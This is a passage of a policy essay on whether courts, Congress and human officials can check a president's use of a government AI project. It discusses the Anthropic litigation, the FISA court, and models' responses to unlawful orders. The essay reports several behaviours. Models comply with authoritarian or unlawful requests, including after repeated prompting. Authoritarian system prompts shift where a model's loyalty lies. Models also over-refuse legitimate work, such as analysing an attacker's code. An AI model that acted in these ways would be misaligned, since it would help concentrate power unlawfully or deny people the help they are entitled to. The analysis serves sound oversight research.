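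The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Lin read the older law as a defence against covert sabotage by hostile parties, which has little to do with a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 law also covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, noted that Anthropic admits training Claude to refuse some tasks. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

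But the wording can't explain why the courts found different motives for decisions that the same officials made in the same week. Lin was also reviewing the 27 February announcements, which are much better evidence of retaliation than a procurement notice because Trump called Anthropic "radical left" in them and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance".

The judges also demanded different amounts of proof. Katsas found "ample support" for the designation. He wrote that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and that a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. Lin examined similar complaints and found little evidence for them. The refusals she examined came from a public health agency that used the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation consisted of a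 remark by an unnamed executive to a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties. Lin said the designation would fail even under "maximum deference".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, makes the best argument for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that national security can't end judicial review, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to use a law written to stop sabotage.

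On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

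### When the lab has no complaint

Both courts reviewed the executive's actions, and the litigation forced officials to defend their reasons in public. In California, the government filed its entire record openly, so the state secrets privilege never came up. But the cases existed only because Anthropic was willing to sue a major customer, and it expected to lose billions of dollars if it didn't.

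Both courts ruled on how the government could treat a supplier that objected to the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. They did not have to decide whether the military may use AI this way. Even if Anthropic had won completely, the Pentagon could still have bought a model from a lab that accepted its terms.

A lab that joined a fused project willingly would have nothing to sue over. Even a reluctant lab might not sue, because labs need the government's help with chips, power and permits, as The Cairo Review points out. If a lab did sue, secrecy could defeat its claim. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court threw out a claim for money that Lincoln had allegedly promised a Civil War spy, because a lawsuit would expose the secret contract. In a 2011 dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, it held that if secrets prevent a court from judging a contractor's defence,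 the court should leave both sides where they were when they sued. Under that rule, the government could keep any weights a lab had handed over before suing.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

A secret court could review the project without waiting for anyone to sue. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to review surveillance. Its eleven members are ordinary federal judges selected by the chief justice for terms of up to seven years. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under the 2008 law challenged in *Clapper*, the judges approve a programme's general rules each year instead of approving individual targets.

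This arrangement avoids two of the charity's problems. Nobody has to prove an injury, because the government must ask the judges for permission before it acts. The judges can also read classified evidence, but they usually hear only the government's side.

The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court were less passive than its approval rate suggests. Critics often point out that the court refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. But its presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially during review. In 2011 another of its judges, John Bates, ruled that part of the NSA's internet surveillance was unconstitutional because it collected tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA had to change its rules before he would approve them.

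The court's dependence on the government for facts is a more serious weakness. Bates complained that the government had disclosed three substantial misrepresentations about the scope of major programmes in less than three years. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The judges who approved the applications had missed these problems. The court also approved the collection of Americans' phone records for years before an appeals court that heard both sides found it unlawful.

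James Robertson, a former judge on the court, said in 2013 that judges need to hear both sides of a case. In 2015 Congress told the court to appoint outside advisers in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless it finds this inappropriate. These advisers can be technical experts, and a court overseeing AI would certainly need some. They would need access to the system itself, because a court that relied on the project's description of its models would have the same problem Bates complained about.

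Secret review also works only if the executive asks for it. The Bush administration didn't seek the court's approval before starting the NSA programme that nearly led officials to resign in 2004. Most of the court's judges weren't told about the programme, and Robertson resigned from the court days after it became public in December 2005.

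## Decisions faster than legislatures and courts

Even when a court hears the case and Congress knows the facts, they can act too late. Judges have to hear both sides, and the two houses have to agree on the wording of a bill, while a fused AI project continues. The project's capabilities could change between reviews, a single action could finish before anyone can intervene, or the project could make more decisions than anyone can examine.

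### Three kinds of speed

Rapid changes in capability mostly weaken the checks that follow a fixed schedule. A committee might learn in March what the project's systems can do and write suitable limits into the defence bill that passes in December. By then the project may be using systems that the committee has never heard of. Annual appropriations, the twice-yearly reports of inspectors general and elections can fall behind in the same way. Courts are less affected because judges usually rule on what officials have already done.

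Court orders and human refusal can stop an action only before it is finished, so they fail when the action is too fast. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, even though its staff were trying to stop the software. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in during the British network test took just over five hours, so even a lawyer who heard about such an attack at the start would struggle to get a court order in time. Speed weakens Congress less, because it rarely tries to stop a single operation and can still punish officials afterwards.

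Courts, inspectors general and other bodies that review cases one at a time can't keep up with a very large number of decisions. In 2016 Australia's government automated its search for overpaid welfare benefits and went from about 20,000 inquiries a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The software spread people's annual income evenly over the year, so people with irregular earnings often seemed to owe money. From March 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The welfare department didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The department kept sending notices until late 2019, and by then it had wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

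### Why speed favours executives

William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), argued that a faster society shifts power to the executive even if nobody amends the constitution. In the classical separation of powers, legislators make general rules for the future, judges review past events, and the executive deals with the present. When economic and social life speeds up, laws go out of date sooner and more problems look urgent. Legislators then tend to give officials wide discretion because they can't keep rewriting the rules. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* quotes Scheuerman's view that liberal democracy depended on a "slow rather than fast passage of time".

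The theory that the executive was designed to act faster than the legislature explains why Congress keeps handing over powers it could have kept. But real executives can be slow, as the US government's uranium committee was before the Manhattan Project, and legislatures can be fast. South Korea's parliament voted against martial law within three hours of its declaration in 2024. The speed of American institutions has varied just as widely.

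### How quickly American checks have worked

| Check | Counted from | Counted to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution, report | Forces enter hostilities | President must report to Congress | 2 |
| Authorisation of force, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | Votes in both houses, 14 September | 3 |
| Pentagon Papers case, 1971 | First newspaper article, 13 June | Supreme Court ruling, 30 June | 17 |
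| Steel seizure case, 1952 | Truman's order, 8 April | Supreme Court ruling, 2 June | 55 |
| War Powers Resolution, time limit | Report due | Fighting must end without approval | 60, plus up to 30 to withdraw |
| Votes against the Iran war, 2026 | First strikes, 28 February | Senate vote, 23 June | 115 |
| Anthropic's case in Washington, 2026 | Designations, 3 March | Appeals ruling, 25 September | 206 |
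| Defence policy law for 2024 | Bill introduced, 18 April 2023 | President signs, 22 December 2023 | 248 |

Agreement among members seems to explain more of this variation than procedure does. Only one member of either house voted against authorising force in 2001. Congress knew about the Iran war from the first day but took 115 days to vote against it. Congress's fastest act in the table also gave a president more power. Members may well be slower to restrict a president from their own party, however much time they have.

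Courts can be quick when the facts are public and somebody asks for urgent relief. On 15 June 1971, the Nixon administration sued to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 15 days later. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that his colleagues had been "almost irresponsibly feverish". Judge Lin blocked the penalties challenged in her court 17 days after Anthropic sued, although the company waited 206 days for the appeals ruling in Washington. If the government obeys an early order like Lin's, that order matters more than the date of the final judgment.

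### The War Powers Resolution

Congress tried to deal with a faster executive in 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. The law requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. The president loses the authority to continue if Congress does nothing, so the law doesn't require Congress to act quickly.

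The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities has worked poorly against presidents who dispute that it applies. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya after 60 days, arguing that such limited operations weren't "hostilities" because US troops faced little risk. Counting from the first strikes, the limit for the Iran war expired at the start of May 2026. The House voted to halt the war a month later, and the Senate followed by 50 votes to 48, according to Zengerle (2026) in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*.

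The Senate adopted a House-passed concurrent resolution on Iran, the first such concurrent resolution to pass both houses (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*). It lacked the force of law (The Week, *Trump vs Congress*, 2026) and didn't go to the president for signature. Congress had passed binding resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed both. In July the conflict escalated, the House passed another measure and the Senate rejected a separate one (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*). The war was still going on in late September, when senators were preparing to vote again (PBS News, *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action*, 2026).

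The law would fit an AI project even less well. Its time limit starts when "United States Armed Forces" enter hostilities, so a government lawyer could argue that AI agents attacking a foreign network from an American data centre don't count as armed forces. The Libya argument would also be easier to make, since no soldier would be at risk.

### What a delay costs when progress speeds up

How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI is improving. The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about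 twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is narrower than "AI progress has doubled" because it concerns one company and relies on benchmark scores, which may not track performance on messier real-world work. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and its figure for all developers together is only 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration probably isn't confined to Anthropic, though. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

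If progress runs *k* times as fast as before, a delay of *D* days allows as much progress as *k* × *D* days did at the former pace. At twice that pace, the 206 days between the Anthropic designations and the appeals ruling would be equivalent to 412 days, the defence bill's 248 days to 496, and the 17 days of the Pentagon Papers case to only 34. With METR's wider range, the 206 days would be equivalent to between 268 and 618. To stay as well informed as before, overseers would have to divide the gap between reviews by *k*. At twice the former pace, an inspector general who reports every six months would need to report every three.

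Doubling the pace of AI progress would therefore be a problem for annual bills and long lawsuits, but not for an urgent court order. But at ten times the former pace, which nobody has observed, the 55 days of the steel case would be long enough for about a year and a half of progress at the former pace. The 206 days of the Anthropic case would be long enough for more than five and a half years of it, which is longer than the period from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2026. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, reports that some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

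Speeding up AI progress tenfold is much harder than speeding up research work tenfold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. After also allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up roughly tenfold for overall progress to double.

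On the same assumptions, making overall progress ten times as fast would require researchers to work more than 200 times as fast, unless computing also grew much faster. A sustained tenfold pace therefore seems some way off, though Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly.

The calculation assumes a steady pace of progress during the delay, so it underestimates how far the models advance in that time if progress is accelerating. It also measures the models' capabilities, not how much power they give a president. A president gains no power from a better model that stays in the laboratory, but might gain a lot if an agency installs an older one everywhere.

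### Can the checks keep up?

The table gives some reason for optimism, because courts and legislatures have acted within days when an issue was visible and urgent. But visibility isn't enough. In September 2026, when AI was in the headlines, some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but the House left anyway. Basu (2026) called agreement on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Some members may not have understood enough to agree on anything. Oliphant (2026) wrote in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* that the average member probably had little idea what was going on.

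Laws can also set limits in advance, so that nobody has to react in time. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020 without anyone having to vote or rule. A law could similarly suspend an AI system's access to military networks if it acted outside an approved list of targets. But a president might want to evade this limit, whereas the exchanges have no wish to evade theirs, so someone other than the president would need to control the suspension.

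Limits set in advance go out of date quickly when they describe the technology. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If Congress required approval for training runs above a certain size, a project could reach the same capability two years later with a ninth of the computing, even at the slowest estimated rate. A rule about use, such as one that forbids an agency from searching Americans' messages without a warrant, doesn't go out of date in this way.

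Physical limits slow the executive too. An AI system can draft a thousand orders in a minute, but the government still needs months or years to build a data centre or a fleet of armed robots. Committees can see such projects in the budget, and companies have to deliver the parts. These limits protect well against a new robot army but poorly against a change to software that agencies have already installed. AI research itself may not slow down soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

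Overseers can also use AI, which would help them most in reviewing large numbers of decisions. Suppose the project makes ten million decisions about individuals in a year and an inspector examines 1,000 of them at random. If one decision in a hundred is unlawful, the inspector is almost certain to find some, but if the project has secretly singled out 200 journalists, there is a 98% chance that the sample includes none of them. An AI reviewer that read all ten million records could find them, if it had access and someone knew what to look for.

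AI would do less to speed up votes and judgments. Forethought expects that advanced systems could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, and recommends building technical expertise in the legislature. A committee with such a system could understand a proposal in an afternoon, but its members would still have to agree, which takes longest, judging by the Iran votes.

### Late discovery and lasting effects

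Secrecy weakens the best of these answers, because courts and legislatures can act in days only once they know what is happening. The secret surveillance court first approved the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records in May 2006. Seven years passed before Snowden's leak let anyone challenge the program, and an appeals court ruled it unlawful two years after that. *D* in the calculation above therefore has to include the time before anyone finds out, which may be most of *D*.

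Outsiders can also be late to learn how fast AI is advancing. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and 113 days had passed by the time it published this.

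Anthropic admitted METR as an outside evaluator, but a classified project might admit none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges Congress to subpoena the company and read the full assessment. The majorities that take over in January could do that without passing a law.

Some decisions are also hard to undo once overseers discover them. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how reversible they are. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. He considers it almost impossible to reverse the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, including one that could automate much of AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it. The weights of the best open models are only about a terabyte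 and fit on a portable drive.

Barnett writes about governments restraining developers, but the same facts would help a president resist Congress. If officials trained a model for domestic surveillance and copied it to several agencies, a law passed eight months later could forbid its use but could hardly guarantee that every copy had been deleted. Judges can avoid that problem by blocking distribution of the model while they decide the case, but only if somebody asks them to before the agencies have their copies.

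## AI systems in place of people who can refuse orders

Courts and legislatures need time to learn about an abuse and react to it, but the people who receive an unlawful order know about it immediately and can refuse it, delay it or tell someone. Every ruler has depended on such people, because nobody can arrest a parliament or read a million letters alone. A fused project could supply AI systems that do this work without objecting.

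### How refusal, delay and leaks work

An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the army, the police, the security services and the civil service, and people in any of them might refuse (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025). *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons officials resist. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration could prosecute them for obeying illegal orders, and they have moral and political commitments of their own.

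An outright refusal is often not enough to stop an order, because the ruler can ask someone else, as Nixon did when two officials wouldn't fire the prosecutor investigating him. Delay is less risky for the official, and it gives courts, legislators or crowds time to act. Outsiders can learn from a leak that there is something to act on. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because soldiers spoke up.

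An order is also more likely to be carried out if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 20 people, and each has a 95% chance of cooperating, independently of the others. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If AI that will follow the order replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%. Real officials don't decide independently, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but copies of one AI model are even less independent. Twenty copies that received the same order would probably all make the same decision, so they would amount to one potential objector instead of twenty.

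### South Korea in December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon could keep it in force only if fewer than 151 managed to vote against it.

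Police blocked the gates, and special forces set off for the assembly by helicopter. For about 40 minutes, Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command refused them permission to cross restricted airspace over Seoul because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak didn't carry out the order. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he too had received an order from his commander to remove legislators, and that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the assembly. Soldiers on their way to seize the election commission's computers dawdled at rest stops and convenience stores after military lawyers objected.

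Some members climbed the fence to get in. At about 1 a.m. the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied about three and a half hours later.

The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. The court found that he had ordered commanders to drag members out of the assembly, which he denied. It also found that the assembly had been able to vote quickly to lift martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, although prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years.

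Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That seems right, but few people refused outright. The army chief issued the decree, the police chiefs closed the gates, and special forces broke windows to get into the building. Many obeyed the first part of their orders and were slow about the rest, which worked only because the legislators used the time to vote.

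No AI system in 2024 could have dragged anyone out of the chamber, but an automated airspace system would probably have approved a properly authorised military flight in seconds. The soldiers would then have arrived about 40 minutes earlier, when far fewer members were inside.

### Singular loyalty without a plot

AI systems have singular loyalty if they obey one person or small group, even when that means breaking the law or acting against the institution they serve. A leader could demand such systems openly, as in Forethought's scenarios of AI-enabled coups, but ordinary procurement could also produce similar systems without anyone planning it.

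Commanders have lawful authority, so an agency will want a system that follows their instructions and ignores everyone else's. Its engineers will test whether an impostor can give the system orders, but they may never test how it responds to an unlawful order from the president, who is at the top of every chain of command.

The specification may also leave conflicts unresolved. "Any lawful use", the phrase Hegseth wanted in every contract, doesn't specify who decides whether a use is lawful, or what a system should do if an inspector general asks for records that a commander wants to withhold. If developers reward the system for completing tasks, it will probably learn to obey the commander in situations the rules don't cover.

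A crisis can then remove the remaining safeguards. Suppose an agency normally spends 90 days testing how a new system handles unlawful orders. During a cyber attack, the president waives the test for a month, and the system works well. Officials renew the waiver, and other agencies copy the system. Each of these decisions could be reasonable, but a year later much of the government depends on software whose response to unlawful orders nobody has tested.

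O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys the law only to keep its principal out of trouble. They illustrate the problem with a prisoner who will lose his eyesight without daily medicine. He can sue a warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold it. But if an AI system running the prison does the same, he can't sue the system, because the federal civil rights statute applies only to persons. He can't sue the staff it deceived either, and the state may be immune.

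Developers' own rules may not make up for the loss of people who can refuse orders. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department. Those models may still refuse some requests because of their training, but outsiders can't easily find out which ones.

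### Were the limits on presidents only practical?

Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argues that the real limits on a president's control of the executive branch have always been practical rather than constitutional. Even a president with the legal right to direct and dismiss every official can't supervise millions of them. In 1952, Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Career officials can delay an instruction, misread it or not know what the president wants.

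Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove these limits by reviewing officials' decisions or by making the decisions itself. Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model where the president disagreed. Officials throughout the government would then have to clear their plans with the model. It could also replace officials in routine cases, which make up most of what agencies do and include benefit claims. A president could make a model that scores asylum claims stricter or more lenient for the whole country at once.

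The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting unit that Trump created in 2025, made a cruder attempt when it asked federal employees to list what they had done that week and set up Meta's Llama 2 model to assess the replies. Rozenshtein says he doesn't know how far the effort got.

An official whose plans are reviewed by an AI model can still leak information or refuse to sign, though the model might report the delay. Replacing the official with a model would leave nobody in that job who could do either.

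In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects the larger change to come from sending information up to the president rather than sending the president's preferences down to officials. He imagines one system in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents for areas such as defence, diplomacy and legal analysis. John F. Kennedy could have used such a system during the Cuban missile crisis to test his advisers' recommendations. Most current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not follow. Some limits would remain, including the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, the law on preserving presidential records and any conditions Congress attached to the funding. The Constitution may also bar a president from handing certain decisions to a machine.

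DiNapoli's model leaves officials in their jobs, so it threatens their ability to refuse orders less directly. But officials who control what a president sees have some influence over what the president does, and a system with access to every agency's files would weaken that influence. It would also show the president which officials were moving slowly. DiNapoli warns that such a model might flatter the president, who would then lose the candid advice that officials sometimes give.

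Goldsmith is more sceptical in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein. He headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel during the 2004 dispute over NSA surveillance, so he has seen from the inside how officials restrain a president. He doubts a model could learn a president's preferences if they aren't stable. In September 2025, US forces attacked a boat they suspected of smuggling drugs, then struck it again. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike, but Rozenshtein guesses he would have ordered it if he had expected no bad publicity. It's hard to know what a model should have learned about Trump's preferences if two experts on the presidency can't tell what he wanted.

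Goldsmith also points out that discussion between agencies brings up facts the president doesn't know, and that a sensible president might prefer to train some systems on trusted subordinates. He doubts that the US government could build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein replies that the systems only need to follow the president better than human officials do, and that even a 10% increase in presidential control would matter a lot. He concedes that full automation may take a long time, but thinks narrow tasks such as scoring asylum claims would be easy to automate.

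Rozenshtein seems right about the direction of change, but nobody has yet shown that the practical limits are disappearing. In May 2026 he and two co-authors wrote that AI had not fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. Goldsmith's most important question is why the change would be bad if voters elect the president and the AI obeys the law, and Rozenshtein answers that nobody is sure how to make it obey the law.

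### Law-following AI

Law-following AI is AI designed to refuse instructions that break the law, whoever gives them, and to avoid illegal methods when it carries out lawful instructions. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors want Congress to require it for sensitive government work. They argue that the law is a more legitimate limit than a company's values because elected legislators made it and courts exist to settle disputes about it. Refusal also matters more in government than elsewhere, because officials' legal immunities make it hard to win damages after they break the law.

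Models can already reason about law fairly well, and deciding what to require of them is the harder problem. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

The proposal covers core parts of constitutional and criminal law rather than every regulation. Designers would still have to decide how certain a system must be before it refuses, and whether it should follow a statute's words or its purpose, which judges have disagreed about for generations. A system that enforced every rule on its own operators without exception might also give harsh or outdated laws effects that legislators never intended.

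Someone also has to interpret the law. An AI system that relied on its own reading might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it across the government. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many questions about executive power never reach a court. Its prediction would also have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance that officials could hide the evidence or that the president would pardon everyone involved. The system could also defer to the president, who has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch and usually leaves this to the attorney general and the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). If Congress required AI systems to reject OLC's opinions, a president could argue that it was intruding on that authority. After *Slaughter*, a court might accept that argument.

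### An order, a legal opinion and an injunction

Suppose the president orders an agency's AI agents to search confidential tax filings for people who give money to refugee charities. The order covers 1.2 million donors to about 300 charities. A statute allows officials to use tax filings only for listed purposes, and this isn't one of them. OLC writes an opinion that the president's national security powers override the statute. One charity with 4,000 donors sues. A district judge rejects OLC's argument and bars the agency from searching those donors' filings while the case continues. The government appeals, but no higher court suspends the judge's order.

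| Rule built into the system | The charity's 4,000 donors | The other 1,196,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow OLC | Searches, violating the court order | Searches | The president's own lawyers decide what is lawful |
| Obey court orders, otherwise follow OLC | Stops | Searches | Only people who sue get protection |
| Predict the final ruling | Stops only if it expects the government to lose | The same | A forecast can override a judge |
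| Apply any judge's reasoning everywhere | Stops | Stops | One mistaken judge can halt a whole programme |

Human officials would normally follow the second rule. OLC's opinion settles the question inside the executive branch until a court orders otherwise. The agency must then obey the order while it appeals, but the judge's reasoning doesn't bind it in its dealings with people who haven't sued.

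The second rule seems a sensible minimum for AI systems too, because it doesn't require them to make their own legal judgements. The fourth would protect everyone immediately, but O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors worry about giving one district judge control over every government system. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress could also require systems to pause for everyone when an action is hard to undo. A pause could lead to deaths during a missile attack, though delaying a search of tax filings by a few weeks would do little harm.

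However, an AI system can obey a court order only if it receives the order. Agency staff who control what the system reads could withhold the order or falsely tell the system that a higher court has suspended it. The courts would need a way to send authenticated orders directly to the system.

An AI system that obeyed court orders would not have helped in South Korea, because no court had time to issue one. For a case like that, a system would need a few fixed prohibitions, such as never helping to stop legislators from voting. Forethought suggests a similar duty not to help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that it would be challenging to assess. Any such rule would also last only as long as nobody could change it. When a president dismisses a general, the other generals see it, but a technician with the model's weights could retrain or replace the model without many people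 noticing.

### How current models respond to unlawful requests

No public test appears to have given a president's orders to the AI systems that agencies use. *The Dictatorship Eval* comes closest. In March 2026, Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, Hall asked openly for help with things like mass surveillance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every such request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code clearly showed an authoritarian purpose, and all five models almost always complied. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. This result matters more, because an official automating repression would mostly send requests of this kind.

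Newer models seem to do better. Free Systems, the newsletter that published Hall's test, reports that Anthropic now uses the test for training and evaluation, and that Claude Opus 4.8 improved. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* gives July 2026 scores from a version with 103 scenarios that the developers hadn't seen. Claude Fable 5 resisted in 91.3% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 11.7%. These figures are secondhand, and the article contradicts itself about another model, so they are best treated as approximate. The article also reports that when the software company Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its own systems that July, commercial models refused to examine the attacker's code, so the company switched to a more compliant Chinese model. An agency frustrated by refusals could also switch to a more compliant model.

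*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 24 models, which refused 23.6% of requests to take power from others. The refusal rate was 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This is mildly encouraging, since many orders in an automated government would come from other agents. But the requests came from ordinary users, and the models' reasoning was switched off.

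A government would also write the standing instructions, or system prompt, that a model receives before any request. *AuAu* (2026) reports that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly increased authoritarian tendencies in 15 of 17 models. This is a serious weakness because a government could change the model's loyalty without retraining it.

For the benchmark in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and took refusals as a sign that a model follows the law. The paper cautions that refusing explicit violations may not be enough to judge a model by, because real conflicts also involve many unclear cases. *WARBENCH* (2026) supports this. It found no connection between how often a model refused military prompts and how lawfully it acted when it took part. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations in its test.

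A model can also refuse people it should help. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that 18 versions of leading models refused 75.4% of requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. In most cases the models had recognised what was wrong with the rule. Yoon's martial law decree was formally a rule, so a model with this tendency might have refused to help legislators get past the police.

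A model that refuses an order may also comply when asked again. *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* describes a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells the subject to give someone increasingly strong shocks. Eleven open-source models went through it 30 times in each of eight conditions, and most reached or came close to the maximum shock before refusing. Some refused in the wrong format, so the controlling software discarded their answers and asked again, and sometimes they then complied. If a model refuses an order 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a commander who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting it to comply at least once. A model that starts afresh each time has no memory of having refused, whereas Colonel Cho remembered his order and testified about it.

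## Rivalry between agencies as a check on the president

Even if a president finds officials willing to carry out an order, another agency may resist it. Agencies have different missions, budgets and information, so one will sometimes obstruct or expose what another is doing, even though both answer to the same president. The president can end an individual official's refusal by replacing that person, but rivalry between agencies tends to last longer because the replacement inherits the same mission and budget to defend.

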